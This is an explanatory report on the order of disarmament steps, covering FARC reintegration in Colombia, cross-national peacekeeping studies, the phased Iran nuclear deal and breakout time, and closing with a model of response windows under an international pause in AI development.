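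The UN Verification Mission in Colombia remains as an outside check. Xinhua's *Security Council renews mandate of UN Verification Mission in Colombia* (2026) reported on 30 October that the mission would stay until 31 October 2027. It would no longer monitor rural reform or the agreement's provisions for ethnic minorities, and would concentrate on reintegration and security guarantees. These are the right tasks to keep if the aim is to protect former fighters, although land and local government also affect their safety.

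### Insecurity or drug money

Several armed groups now in Colombia grew out of the FARC. People often say either that these dissidents went back to war because the state could not keep former fighters safe, or that they never wanted to give up the cocaine trade.

The order of events counts against insecurity as the main reason dissident groups formed. The first large group, built around the FARC's First Front in Colombia's coca-growing south-east, announced in mid-2016 that it would not demobilize. Nobody had yet disarmed, so the killings of disarmed fighters cannot explain the decision, though memories of the earlier killings of Patriotic Union members might have contributed.

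Márquez's return to arms is harder to classify. In August 2019, with well over a hundred former fighters dead, he announced a new rebellion and accused the state of betraying the agreement. One of the men beside him, Jesús Santrich, faced extradition to the United States on a charge of conspiring to export cocaine after the agreement was signed. Santrich denied the charge. If it was true, drug income had drawn him back before insecurity did, but if he was innocent, he had reason to think the legal promises were worthless. In either case he feared prison, which is a different threat from being killed by gunmen.

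Leaders' motives also do little to explain how the groups became so large. The government claims that membership of all Colombia's armed groups has risen by about 24,000 since the agreement, from 6,000 to almost 30,000, though ABC News notes that nobody could independently verify the increase. Of the 14,000 who disarmed, more than 11,000 remain in the reintegration process and about 500 have been killed. That leaves at most 2,500, some of whom must have died naturally or moved away. Even if all of them had rejoined an armed group, they would make up only about a tenth of the increase.

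Most of today's members must therefore be new recruits, and many are very young. In late May 2026 two dissident factions fought each other in Guaviare, and officials recovered the bodies of close to 50 people, presumably combatants. The United Nations reported that eleven were children, who could have been no older than eight when the FARC signed the agreement.

Drug money explains this growth better than the insecurity of former fighters does. When the FARC left its territory, other groups moved in to fight over the land and the business it had controlled, as Arab News describes, and illegal mining has added to the profits. But this income also causes much of the insecurity. A group that wants to control a coca-growing valley has reason to threaten a former guerrilla who knows the paths and has influence with the farmers, and to kill him if he refuses to work for it. Insecurity probably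 matters most to former fighters like him, who had meant to stay out of armed groups.

### What keeps people from going back

In *Explaining Recidivism of Ex-combatants in Colombia* (2018), Oliver Kaplan and Enzo Nussio matched a representative survey of people who had left guerrilla and paramilitary groups before the FARC agreement with police records showing which of them later returned to crime or armed groups. Those with strong family ties and more schooling were less likely to return. Those with antisocial personality traits were more likely to, as were those with criminal groups nearby.

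These are correlations, and a person's determination to leave violence behind may explain both finishing school and avoiding crime. They are still useful for deciding what to try. A reintegration programme can pay for classes and help people live with their families, but it can do much less about a nearby criminal group. Even a good programme in a dangerous district may therefore achieve little until someone deals with the group.

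The best-known study to question the benefits of DDR is *Demobilization and Reintegration* (2007), for which Macartan Humphreys and Jeremy Weinstein surveyed 1,043 former fighters in Sierra Leone and compared those who had gone through the DDR programme with those who had not. They found little evidence that participants did better at finding work, winning acceptance from their communities or breaking with their old factions. Fighters from units that had abused civilians had the most trouble gaining acceptance, whether or not they had gone through the programme.

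The programme may still have been useful. Fighters were not assigned to it at random, and those who stayed out may have needed less help. It may also have helped non-participants by making the whole country safer, a benefit that comparing the two groups would miss. Collecting weapons from both sides at once could have been essential to ending the war even if six months of carpentry lessons did not help the average trainee. Still, the study weakens the case for judging reintegration by the number of people trained.

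Christopher Blattman and Jeannie Annan studied a programme in Liberia that offered farm training, counselling and supplies to former fighters who were mining illegally or occupying rubber plantations. Offers were made at random, so the comparison was much fairer than in Sierra Leone and gives stronger evidence about what can work. More than a year later, men who had accepted were farming more and spending less time on illegal work. They were also less interested in fighting as mercenaries in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire. This effect was largest among men whose supplies had not arrived and who were expecting a cash payment instead.

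A future payment gives a former fighter something to lose, much as a continuing benefit can keep the parties to an agreement committed after the last cut in forces. The payment is an incentive only while the recipient believes it will arrive, and it cannot protect someone whom an armed group has ordered to join or leave.

Colombia is withdrawing some of these continuing benefits. In February 2026 its reintegration agency stopped the monthly allowance for about 2,600 former fighters with formal jobs, because money was short. Ending support for people who have found work is defensible, but former fighters asked for a more gradual change, and losing the allowance as soon as they sign a first contract makes formal work less attractive. The agency reportedly faces a 37% budget cut in 2027. Many former fighters also farm land they still have no title to, which makes it hard to borrow against or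 invest in. One group that had to move after its leader was killed in 2020 received about 500 hectares in Meta only in the spring of 2026.

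## What cross-national studies show about timing and guarantees

Colombia's experience shows that disarmed fighters can remain in danger, but no country can repeat its peace process with the steps in a different order. Political scientists therefore compare many civil wars to see which features of a settlement are associated with lasting peace. They have learned a fair amount about outside guarantees and peacekeepers, less about the wording of agreements, and very little about which side disarmed first.

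### Guarantees and the step from signing to peace

Walter's 2002 book covers civil wars that began between 1940 and 1992. The parties held formal talks in 51% of them, and 62% of those negotiations produced a signed agreement. The parties never carried out almost half of these agreements, so only about a third of negotiations led to a settlement that took effect.

The book examines separately what leads enemies to negotiate, to reach a bargain, and to sign and carry out a settlement. The costs of the war strongly affected whether talks began, and a military stalemate or a mediator helped the parties reach a bargain. But whether they signed and then carried out a settlement depended mainly on an outside guarantee of their security and on specific promises of power or territory.

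In Walter's 1940–1990 data, all six guaranteed settlements held, while two of the other eleven negotiations succeeded. If guarantees were unrelated to success, the chance that all six would be among the eight successes would be about 1 in 440.

With so few cases, a single coding decision matters. Walter counts Lebanon's war of 1975–76 as ending in a successful settlement that lasted at least five years, while most histories describe one Lebanese civil war that continued until 1990. If Lebanon counts as a failure, five of the six guaranteed settlements held, and the probability of a result at least that favourable to guarantees arising by chance rises to about 1 in 57, which is still low but much weaker evidence.

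Even if coincidence is ruled out, guarantees may not have caused the success, because outside powers may prefer to protect agreements they expect the parties to keep. Walter looked for this in the 2002 book and found surprisingly few links between guarantees and other conditions that favour peace. The parties' intentions are harder to check. Walter excluded talks in which one side was obviously unwilling to yield, and treated readiness to accept supervision as one sign of good faith. This makes the remaining cases more comparable, but a researcher who knows how a war ended may find it easier to see good faith in the talks that succeeded.

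In 2001, Caroline Hartzell, Matthew Hoddie and Donald Rothchild studied how long peace lasted after civil wars that ended in a negotiated settlement between 1945 and 1998. According to Fortna (2004), in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, they found that peace lasted substantially longer with third-party involvement, and also lasted longer after long wars. Territorial autonomy for threatened groups helped too. Their study supports Walter's account of what happens after a settlement, but it leaves out failed negotiations, so it cannot show whether guarantees help parties reach a settlement.

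### Peacekeepers and the risk of another war

Early studies of peacekeeping had conflicting results, even when they used the same data. Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis found in 2000 that UN missions with large civilian components improved the chances of peace two years after a war. Amitabh Dubey reanalysed their data with methods that track how long peace lasts and found that peacekeeping had no significant effect.

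Fortna adapted the same data to follow 115 periods of peace during or after civil wars, up to the end of 1999. Fighting between the same parties resumed in 47 of them. It resumed in 42% of the cases without peacekeepers and 39% of those with them, which would suggest that peacekeeping makes little difference.

Peacekeepers go more often to wars that neither side has won. Fortna found that they went to 11% of cases where one side had won, compared with over 60% of those that ended in a treaty and over 78% of those that ended in an informal truce. Peace is usually more stable after a victory because the loser can no longer fight. A comparison of all cases with and without peacekeepers is therefore skewed, because those with peacekeepers include more of the difficult ones.

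Fortna's list of post-Cold War cases shows how this can hide an effect. The table gives the number of cases in which war resumed.

| How the war had ended | Without UN peacekeepers | With UN peacekeepers |
|---|---|---|
| Victory for one side | 3 of 14 (21%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| No clear winner | 8 of 16 (50%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| All cases | 11 of 30 (37%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |

Where nobody had won, war returned in half the cases without UN peacekeepers and about a third of those with them. The totals are still almost identical because nearly half of the cases without peacekeepers were victories. The numbers are small, though, and if peace had held in two more of the 16 cases in the middle row, the gap would almost have disappeared.

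Besides how a war ended, Fortna adjusted for the number of deaths, the length of the war, the size of the government's army and several other factors. Fortna estimates that peacekeeping cuts the risk of another war by more than 55%, while Caplan (2017), in *Why Peace endures*, puts Fortna's figure for UN missions after the Cold War at about 50%. If a country faced a 10% risk of war each year, cutting that annual risk by 55% would lower its risk over five years from 41% to 21%.

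Such adjustments work only for things that researchers can measure. Most UN missions need the parties' consent, and a party that plans to attack has a good reason to refuse. Peacekeepers may therefore go to wars that look difficult on those measures but whose leaders are unusually willing to stop fighting, which would make peacekeeping look more effective than it is. Fortna also warns that only 55 cases come from the period after the Cold War, few for a model with about ten explanatory factors.

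Fortna's 2008 book covers 60 civil wars that reached a ceasefire between 1989 and 2000, about half of which had UN peacekeepers. *Pay for Peace*, an article in Columbia Magazine, reports that peacekeepers helped both when they were well armed and when they only observed disarmament and elections. This is hard to reconcile with Walter's view that a guarantor must be willing to use force, because unarmed observers cannot punish an attack. They may help by investigating suspicious troop movements before the other side stops disarming. The article also reports that Fortna considered cash handouts one of the most important factors in keeping the peace.

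In the full data, war resumed after two of eight observer missions and six of 13 enforcement missions, which can impose peace by force. But every enforcement mission went to a war with at least three factions, and such wars are harder to settle. The figures therefore don't show that a government should send observers instead of soldiers.

Later research is more favourable to peacekeeping. PRIO's *U.N. Peacekeeping Really Can Be Effective. Here's How We Tabulated This* describes an evaluation that also counted shorter wars, less violence during them and less spread to neighbouring countries. It concluded that earlier studies had significantly underestimated the benefits. The case for sending peacekeepers is fairly good, but these studies compare wars with and without missions, regardless of the disarmament timetable, so they do not show that any particular order of disarmament is safer.

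### What the agreements promise

In *Fostering Peace After Civil War* (2009), Michaela Mattes and Burcu Savun distinguish settlement provisions that reduce fear, such as third-party guarantees and power-sharing, from those that raise the cost of returning to war, such as separating the armies or supplying foreign aid.

In the earlier payoff example, a fear-reducing provision would shrink the rebels' loss if the government attacked them after they disarmed. A cost-increasing provision might take away aid worth 6 from a government that attacked. An attack would then be worth 9 to the government instead of 15, which is less than the 10 it gains from peace.

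Mattes and Savun studied agreements from 1945 to 2005 and found that cost-increasing provisions, which make betrayal less attractive, improved the chances of peace. Among the fear-reducing provisions, political power-sharing looked the most promising. Their results thus support cost-increasing provisions more strongly than guarantees alone. Other researchers disagree about which form of power-sharing works. Caplan reports that Martin found more durable peace where the parties shared territory and balanced their numbers in the armed forces than where their leaders simply divided government posts.

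Mattes and Savun later argued in *Information, Agreement Design, and the Durability of Civil War Settlements* (2010) that uncertainty about military strength can outlast the fighting and lead to another war, but that a well-designed agreement can guard against it. Undeclared weapons are one source of that uncertainty.

The best recent data on DDR cover what peace agreements contain. *Costly Concessions* (Palik 2025) examines 292 agreements from 1975 to 2021. Only 78, about 27%, provided for disarmament, demobilization and reintegration together. Palik compared these 78 on 12 features, including how precise and how coercive they were. Third parties had a role in 62%, and 55% set up a national DDR commission.

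Many other agreements included only some of the DDR components. Palik, Rivera Celestino and colleagues (2025), in *Disarmament, demobilization, and reintegration in peace agreements (1975–2021)*, found at least one component in 47% of all agreements. They also found that different conditions lead parties to include different combinations of components. This is useful for studying how parties select combinations, but it does not show which combinations keep the peace.

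Peace agreements also contain little detail about sequence. Muggah (2013), in *Negotiating disarmament and demobilisation*, reviewed 37 comprehensive accords and found that none devoted more than about a page to disarmament. Negotiators often settle the timetable later and then revise it. El Salvador changed its calendar three times in 1992. In Sierra Leone, the rule that both sides would disarm together in each district came from a communiqué almost two years after the Lomé Accord. A dataset based only on the Lomé Accord would therefore describe the disarmament effort that collapsed in 2000 and the one that succeeded in 2001 in the same way.

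### How a useless clause can look effective

Researchers disagree about whether promising DDR in an agreement makes peace last longer. *Exploring the impact of the disarmament, demobilisation and reintegration process* (González Peña, 2017) measured whether peace had survived two and five years after an agreement. Peace survived more often when agreements had DDR provisions, especially when they promised reintegration. *Failure of Peace and the Disarmament, Demobilisation and Reintegration (DDR)* (González Peña, 2021) acknowledges that earlier studies had suggested DDR programmes do not strengthen peace.

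The difference may arise because the three parts of DDR have different effects, as González Peña argues. Another possible reason is that parties who expect peace to last have more reason to plan for their fighters' civilian lives. Donors may also be more willing to fund reintegration where the prospects look good.

Suppose there are 100 settlements, and a reintegration clause has no effect on any of them. In 50, both sides sincerely want peace, and each settlement has an 80% chance of lasting five years. In the other 50, one side has doubts, and the chance is 40%. The parties include the clause in 40 of the first 50 settlements and 10 of the other 50.

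Of the 50 settlements with the clause, 36 should last, 32 of them sincere and four doubtful. Of the 50 without it, 24 should last. A researcher who could not observe the parties' sincerity would find survival rates of 72% and 48%, and might wrongly attribute the 24-point difference to the clause.

Selection can therefore bias results in either direction. Peacekeepers look less useful than they are if they are sent to the hardest wars. Ambitious agreements can look more useful than they are because they are signed where peace was already most likely. Several kinds of selection may operate at once, so knowing that selection exists is not enough to correct an estimate.

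### What parties carry out, and when

What parties promise and what they do can differ widely, as the delays in El Salvador and the Philippines showed. The Peace Accords Matrix at Notre Dame helps researchers measure this gap by scoring, year by year, how far parties have carried out each type of provision. Joshi and colleagues used these scores for their election study, which comes closer than most to testing the order of steps. Notre Dame researchers have also tracked each commitment in Colombia's 2016 agreement and tested whether international support helped the parties carry it out. The Colombian data are much more detailed, but data from one country cannot show which sequence leads to more durable peace.

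A newer dataset, *DDR-40*, covers 83 DDR programmes between 1980 and 2020. Sally Sharif introduced it in *Why do Armed Groups Return to War after Disarmament, Demobilization, and Reintegration?* (2026). It scores disarmament, demobilization and reintegration separately for each year, and also records amnesties, prisoner releases and political reforms. Researchers can use it to study whether armed groups are more likely to return to war when disarmament progresses faster than the other promises are fulfilled.

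Annual scores would still miss much of what happened in the best-documented exchanges. GAM handed over its 840 weapons in Aceh between September and December 2005, while the government withdrew its troops. In El Salvador, the exchange of demobilization for reforms took place almost entirely in 1992. If a dataset records both sides' steps under the same year, it cannot show which side moved first or how long the other took to respond. A direct test would need dates for each handover and each concession, preferably to the nearest week.

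Even with accurate dates, it would be hard to tell whether slow disarmament leads to war or the expectation of war slows disarmament. Fighters hand in weapons when the ceasefire is holding and stop when they expect an attack. Angola's demobilization ended when its war resumed, so a low final score for demobilization would partly result from the war it was meant to explain. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring progress at a fixed date, such as six months after signing, and counting only wars that start later. But a party that secretly plans to fight will probably disarm slowly from the beginning, so slow disarmament would predict war without having caused it.

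*Timing Matters*, a working paper by Gong and Cho, examines timing more directly by comparing months with and without UN-led DDR in 23 countries from 1989 to 2019. They measure fighting between non-government armed groups, such as rival militias. They argue that DDR can provoke such fighting by leaving out some groups or treating others better. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, for example, fighters under the militia commander Kakule Sekuli LaFontaine joined the army, then formed a new armed group after learning that other militias had received better terms.

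In the model with the most controls, the odds of fighting were about nine times higher in the month after DDR activity, but only about 2.3 times higher during a mission's first year. If the usual chance of fighting in a month were 20%, these increases would raise it to about 70% and 37% respectively.

These differences are too large to attribute to DDR alone. The UN runs DDR where there are many armed groups, and those places would have more fighting between militias even without a programme. Gong and Cho control for income, democracy and the exclusion of ethnic groups, but not for the number of armed groups. Missions may also start early where disarmament is easy. In Guatemala, one of their examples of a quick start, the UN disarmed and demobilized nearly 3,000 rebels within three months. The advantage of starting early is also no longer statistically significant in their fullest model when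 "early" means the first six months.

The result is still a useful warning against leaving armed groups out of a programme. It is less informative about the window of vulnerability, because Gong and Cho measure time from the peacekeepers' arrival and do not record which group disarmed first. If two missions both began DDR in month three, one disarming only the rebels and the other disarming both sides together, they would look the same in the data.

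### The evidence for each claim

Few cross-national studies directly examine who disarmed first. More generally, Rivera Celestino and Palik (2025) say in *DDR provisions in peace agreements* that a lack of systematic data has limited conclusions about DDR's effect on peace. Negotiators therefore have to rely on case studies and theory for most questions about sequencing.

| Claim | Main evidence | Strength |
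|---|---|---|
| Peacekeepers reduce the risk of renewed war | Fortna and the later evaluation described by PRIO | Fairly strong, though consent may exaggerate the effect |
| Outside guarantees help parties carry out a settlement | Walter; Hartzell and colleagues | Moderate: a large difference, but few cases |
| Raising the cost of a new war and sharing power help peace last | Mattes and Savun | Moderate, but based on promises in agreements |
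| Later elections, or elections after accommodation measures, are safer | Brancati and Snyder; Joshi and colleagues | Moderate, but not a test of who disarmed first |
| Including DDR in an agreement makes peace last longer | González Peña, against earlier studies | Weak and disputed |
| Starting DDR early limits fighting between armed groups | Gong and Cho | Weak: one working paper with serious selection problems |
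| Matched steps are safer than one side disarming first | Formal models; cases such as Aceh and Sierra Leone | Plausible, but largely untested across countries |

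## Phased obligations in the Iran nuclear deal

Most civil-war data lack the exact dates needed to test sequencing, but the Iran nuclear deal had a detailed schedule. Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) on 14 July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and an annex fixed the order of the steps. Iran had no nuclear weapons and said it wanted none, so it was giving up the ability to build one quickly.

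### How breakout time works

Breakout time is how long a party that decides to violate a limit would need to gain the capability the limit denies it. For Iran, it usually means the time needed to make enough material for one bomb, as the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* explains. Building a working weapon would take longer. The US government made breakout time its main test of the deal. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), a sceptical analysis, describes the Secretary of State's aim as lengthening it from "about two months" to "a minimum of a year".

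Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, while weapons-grade uranium contains about 90%. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas, and engineers measure this work in separative work units (SWUs). The Washington Institute, a US think tank, estimates that enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 SWUs. Before the deal, Iran was running about 9,000 of its oldest centrifuge model, the IR-1, and each did 0.75 to 1 SWU a year.

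At 0.8 SWUs each a year, 9,000 machines would provide 600 SWUs a month and take about eight months to enrich enough natural uranium for a bomb. But most of the work goes into the first few per cent of enrichment, so a country that already has enriched uranium is much closer to having enough for a bomb than one would expect from the percentages. The table gives rounded estimates from the standard formula for separative work, assuming Iran has enough of each starting material.

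| Starting material | Work left for one bomb's worth | Time with 9,000 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 5,000 SWUs | 8 months |
| Uranium enriched to 3.5% | 1,500 SWUs | 2.5 months |
| Uranium enriched to 20% | 500 SWUs | 25 days |
| Uranium enriched to 60% | 100 SWUs | 5 days |

Making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb requires about 1,300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas enriched to 3.5%. Iran had more than that before the deal, so its breakout time, the time needed to make enough for one bomb, was two to three months.

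The deal limited Iran to 5,060 working IR-1 centrifuges, an enrichment level of 3.67% and a 300 kg stock of enriched uranium. The centrifuges could do about 340 separative work units (SWUs) a month. The stock was less than a quarter of the 1,300 kg needed for one bomb, so it would save Iran only about 800 of the 5,000 SWUs required. The remaining 4,200 would take a little over 12 months, or ten months if each centrifuge did one SWU a year, which Brookings' *Iranian Breakout Timelines in a Comprehensive Deal* considered a reasonable assumption.

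### Relief prepared first and released later

Both sides had some practice at exchanging nuclear limits for sanctions relief, because an interim agreement had been in force since January 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2016). The table shows the order of steps in the full deal, based on *Annex V*, from the EU's foreign service (EEAS). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had to certify that Iran had taken its steps.

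| Date | Iran | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption Day, 18 October 2015 | Starts preparing to meet the limits | EU and US issue the legal acts for sanctions relief, without effect yet |
| By 16 January 2016 | Removes centrifuges, reduces its uranium stock and disables a reactor | Waits for the IAEA's report |
| Implementation Day, 16 January 2016 | IAEA confirms that Iran has complied | UN, EU and US relief takes effect |
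| Transition Day, due October 2023 | Seeks ratification of stricter inspection rules | EU ends further sanctions; US government asks Congress to end the sanctions it has waived |
| Termination Day, due October 2025 | Remains bound by the longer limits | UN resolution on the deal expires |

Iran carried out the physical work before sanctions were lifted. It cut the centrifuges at its Natanz plant from over 16,000 to 5,060 (Davenport, 2016, *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, January 21*). A US government statement reproduced by USIP says Iran also shipped out 25,000 pounds of enriched uranium, or about 11 tonnes. According to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*, Iran received natural uranium in return and could exempt some material in waste from the 300 kg cap.

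Unlike GAM in Aceh, Iran had to complete almost all its early steps before it received the main benefit, sanctions relief. It ran the risk of not getting that relief for only about three months, and the other governments had already signed the documents that would grant it. Unlike Turkey under its PKK law, the United States could not withhold the certificate of compliance, because the IAEA issued it.

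### What each side could undo

Iran kept its surplus centrifuges, which the IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) records as stored at Natanz under continuous monitoring. Iran had also filled the core of its unfinished Arak reactor, a possible source of plutonium, with concrete to make it unusable.

| Concession | How to undo it | Ease of undoing it |
|---|---|---|
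| Iran stored its surplus centrifuges | Reinstall them | Months of work, in view of inspectors |
| Iran shipped out enriched uranium | Enrich more | Many months with the permitted machines |
| Iran disabled the Arak core | Build a new one | Slow and expensive |
| US waived sanctions laws | President stops waiving them | Immediate |
| EU ended its economic sanctions | Member governments agree to restore them | Quick on paper, but needs agreement |
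| UN ended its sanctions | One participant triggers "snapback" | About two months from the first complaint |

FPRI objected that the official estimate of a 12-month breakout time under the deal assumed Iran would leave its stored centrifuges alone. If Iran reinstalled 1,000 IR-1s a month while enriching, the breakout time would fall to between seven and eight months. Inspectors would probably notice early, though, because they were monitoring the stored machines.

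The UN Security Council normally has to pass a resolution to impose sanctions, and Russia or China could have vetoed it. To avoid this, the snapback rule in the Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* let a participating state notify the Council of serious non-compliance, after which the Council would have to vote on whether to continue the sanctions relief. If it did not pass a resolution to continue the relief within 30 days, the old sanctions would return, so a single permanent member could restore them with a veto.

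Before going to the Council, the complaining state was supposed to use a dispute process that could take 35 days. The full procedure would therefore take 65 days if nobody extended it. Subtracting this from the breakout time gives the response window, which is how long a violation can go undetected and still leave time for the response to take effect before breakout. The window was about 300 days with a one-year breakout time, and would have been about ten days with the earlier breakout time of 2.5 months.

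Traditional sampling at an enrichment plant could take three weeks to produce results, so detection would then have come too late. Davenport describes a new IAEA monitor that measured enrichment at Natanz continuously. However, restoring sanctions does not physically stop a centrifuge. JINSA (2022), a US think tank that opposed the deal, warned that a breakout time below two months could make it hard even for the United States and its partners to detect and respond effectively to a rapid attempt to build a bomb.

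Iran had no equivalent of snapback. If another government broke its promise, Iran could complain and then stop complying itself. The deal includes Iran's statement that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop complying "in whole or in part". The Congressional Research Service also noted that some experts found it hard to predict whether governments would actually reimpose sanctions.

### The American withdrawal and Iran's answer

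President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored US sanctions later that year. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) points out that Iran had been complying. European governments stayed in the deal but could do little to replace what Iran had lost. Under the deal, the United States had mainly lifted sanctions on non-American companies. Once these returned, European firms doing business with Iran risked losing access to the US market, even though European law allowed the business.

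Iran waited a year before responding to the US withdrawal. On 8 May 2019 it announced that it would let its uranium stock grow, and on 7 July it moved to exceed the 3.67% enrichment limit. JINSA's *If Time Runs Out Again* (2019) judged that the larger stock alone would shrink breakout time "steadily and significantly, but not precipitously". By the earlier calculation, Iran's 5,060 permitted centrifuges could produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb in about four and a half months if they started with 1,300 kg of low-enriched uranium, compared with 12 months if they started with 300 kg.

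Iran took further steps away from the deal at intervals, which left the other governments time to offer something in return. This resembled a programme of small reciprocal cuts in reverse. In January 2020 Iran said it would no longer observe the limits on its centrifuges. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) argued that nobody speculating in public knew the new breakout time, but that it was still longer than before the deal. Albright and Burkhard's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (2020) estimated the breakout time at 3.8 months in late February, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6.

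In 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60%. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2022) estimated that its breakout time was zero by September 2022. They judged that Iran had more than enough 60% enriched uranium to make a nuclear explosive directly, and that it could enrich this uranium to 90% within a few weeks using only a few groups of advanced centrifuges.

Iran could easily reverse some of this by diluting its uranium, which would take weeks or months, but it would keep the knowledge it had gained from building and running better centrifuges. A return to the 2015 limits would therefore no longer have restored the position of 2016, and the old terms lost value the longer both sides waited.

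### Strikes, snapback and war

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the 12-day campaign. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the known enrichment plants, but Iran then barred inspectors from the bombed sites, so the outside world knew less about what remained.

The snapback option was due to expire on 18 October 2025. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in late August, and UN sanctions returned at the end of September. The expiry date gave the three governments a reason to act, because if they had waited another month, they would have lost the ability to restore sanctions over a veto. The United States had tried to use snapback in 2020, but most Council members held that it had given up the right by leaving the deal.

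Russia and China could not stop snapback, as its designers had intended. But the designers had prepared for Iranian cheating in a working agreement, and by 2025 the agreement had largely collapsed. The sanctions punished violations that Iran had begun after the American withdrawal, and could not restore the trade that would have given Iran a reason to comply again.

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, during nuclear talks. Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire on 8 April, and Trump and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a memorandum on 17 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026), Iran agreed, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. The two sides gave themselves 60 days, with possible extensions, to negotiate a final deal covering enrichment.

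This reversed part of the 2015 order. CBS News' *Read the 14 points of the agreement between Iran and the U.S* (2026) reported that Iran could export oil as soon as the memorandum was signed, before diluting any uranium. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) described the relief as a waiver that did not permanently end sanctions. The memorandum also committed the United States to end all sanctions, presumably as part of the final deal. Earlier CBS News reporting, carried in Iran Herald's *Chance for Peace*, described a longer sequence in which Iran would stop enriching uranium for 15 to 20 years and receive money in stages as it complied.

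The ceasefire broke down within two weeks. In September Iran made a new offer to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, which it had closed during the war, and to begin nuclear talks. On 11 October Mohsen Rezaei, a senior security official, said Washington had accepted some of Iran's seven conditions but called the response inadequate, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Iran Threaten Escalation as Diplomacy Stalls* (2026). A month later Trump said the United States did not need a deal, according to the association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

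Inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites. In November the IAEA asked to inspect the tunnels at Isfahan where it believes Iran is storing its uranium enriched to 60%, and noted regular vehicle traffic at the entrance. It was also worried about an enrichment plant that Iran had declared the day before the 2025 strikes began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quoted the agency as saying it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

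Even a plant with a capacity of 1,000 separative work units a year, about a seventh of what Iran was using before the deal, could make a bomb's worth of uranium in about five weeks if it started with uranium already enriched to 60%. Starting with natural uranium, it would need five years. This doesn't show that Iran has such a plant in working order or has decided to build a bomb, but nobody outside Iran can now give a reliable breakout time, because the estimate depends on machines and material that inspectors cannot see.

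### Competing explanations for the collapse

Supporters argue that phasing protected both sides. Iran limited its programme before it received sanctions relief, and a year after Implementation Day the Department of Energy's *Secretary Moniz Statement on Anniversary of JCPOA Implementation Day* (2017) still put its breakout time at a year or more. Some of that protection outlasted the American withdrawal. Albright and Burkhard's estimate of breakout time 21 months after the withdrawal was still above the two to three months of 2015. Iran, for its part, could respond to the withdrawal because it had kept its centrifuges and expertise.

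The events support the claim about the other governments' protection better than the claim about Iran's. Iran responded gradually, and its response did not restore the sanctions relief. A rebel who retrieves a stored rifle can defend himself with it immediately, but a state cannot defend itself with enriched uranium until it has made the uranium into a weapon. Rebuilding the stock gave Iran something to bargain with, but it also gave Iran's enemies a reason to attack before it could go further.

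Critics thought the deal was too weak to last, and some of their evidence came from its defenders. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* quotes President Barack Obama as admitting that by years 13 to 15, breakout times "would have shrunk almost down to zero". The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) found that Iran planned to install more powerful centrifuges from year 11. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics also complained that sanctions relief would help Iran extend its influence in the region and that UN limits on its arms trade and missiles would end within five to eight years.

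The expiry dates cannot have directly caused the deal's collapse, because the main nuclear limits were still in force in 2018. The cap on centrifuges was due to last until January 2026, and the caps on enrichment and uranium stocks until January 2031. But a known end date can weaken cooperation long before it arrives, as it does in models of gradual disarmament. The expiry dates let opponents argue that the United States was giving up its leverage for temporary limits. However, abandoning the deal did not postpone the danger Obama described for around 2030, since Iran's breakout time reached zero by 2022.

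Others conclude that no sequence can bind a party whose government changes. Iran foresaw this risk. Common Dreams (2015) reported in April that Iranian negotiators wanted the Security Council to endorse the deal before a new US president took office in 2017. They obtained the resolution, but it did not stop the next president from ending the waivers. The plan did not require the US government to ask Congress for permanent relief until 2023, so for up to eight years the president alone could cancel the relief Iran depended on.

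This explanation best fits the US withdrawal in May 2018, because Iran was complying and it was US policy that changed. A vote in Congress to approve the deal might have made withdrawal harder, but many members opposed the deal in 2015, so demanding a vote would probably have ended the talks. Congress could also have reversed its position later.

The order of steps still affected what each side had left when the American position changed. Iran could have sought more of its relief early and in an irreversible form, such as money from frozen accounts, and delayed its own irreversible steps, such as disabling the Arak core. The other governments would have had good reason to resist, because that order would have left them more exposed if Iran broke the deal.

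## Breakout time and reversibility in limits on AI

Iran's breakout time fell after 2018 because Iran stopped complying and added uranium and better centrifuges. If two countries paused AI development, breakout time could fall even while both complied, because they might keep building data centres for ordinary business. A country that secretly broke the pause would then have far more compute than when the pause began.

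In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) works out how this affects the response window. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind it both stop trying to build more capable AI but continue safety research. If the follower secretly restarts, the leader has to find out and respond before the follower catches up.

### Why the window shrinks

The follower can advance through its own research or by copying ideas from the leader. In Gan's example, copying accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at first. This share falls as the follower gets closer to the leader, because there is less left to copy.

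In a simplified version of the model, suppose the follower is 100 units behind, its own research closes 3.4 units a month, and copying closes 13.2% of the remaining gap each month. The follower initially gains 16.6 units a month, and at that rate it would catch up in six months. But by the time the gap is down to 20 units, it gains only about 6 units a month. Catching up therefore takes 12 months, twice as long as the leader's six-month lead suggests.

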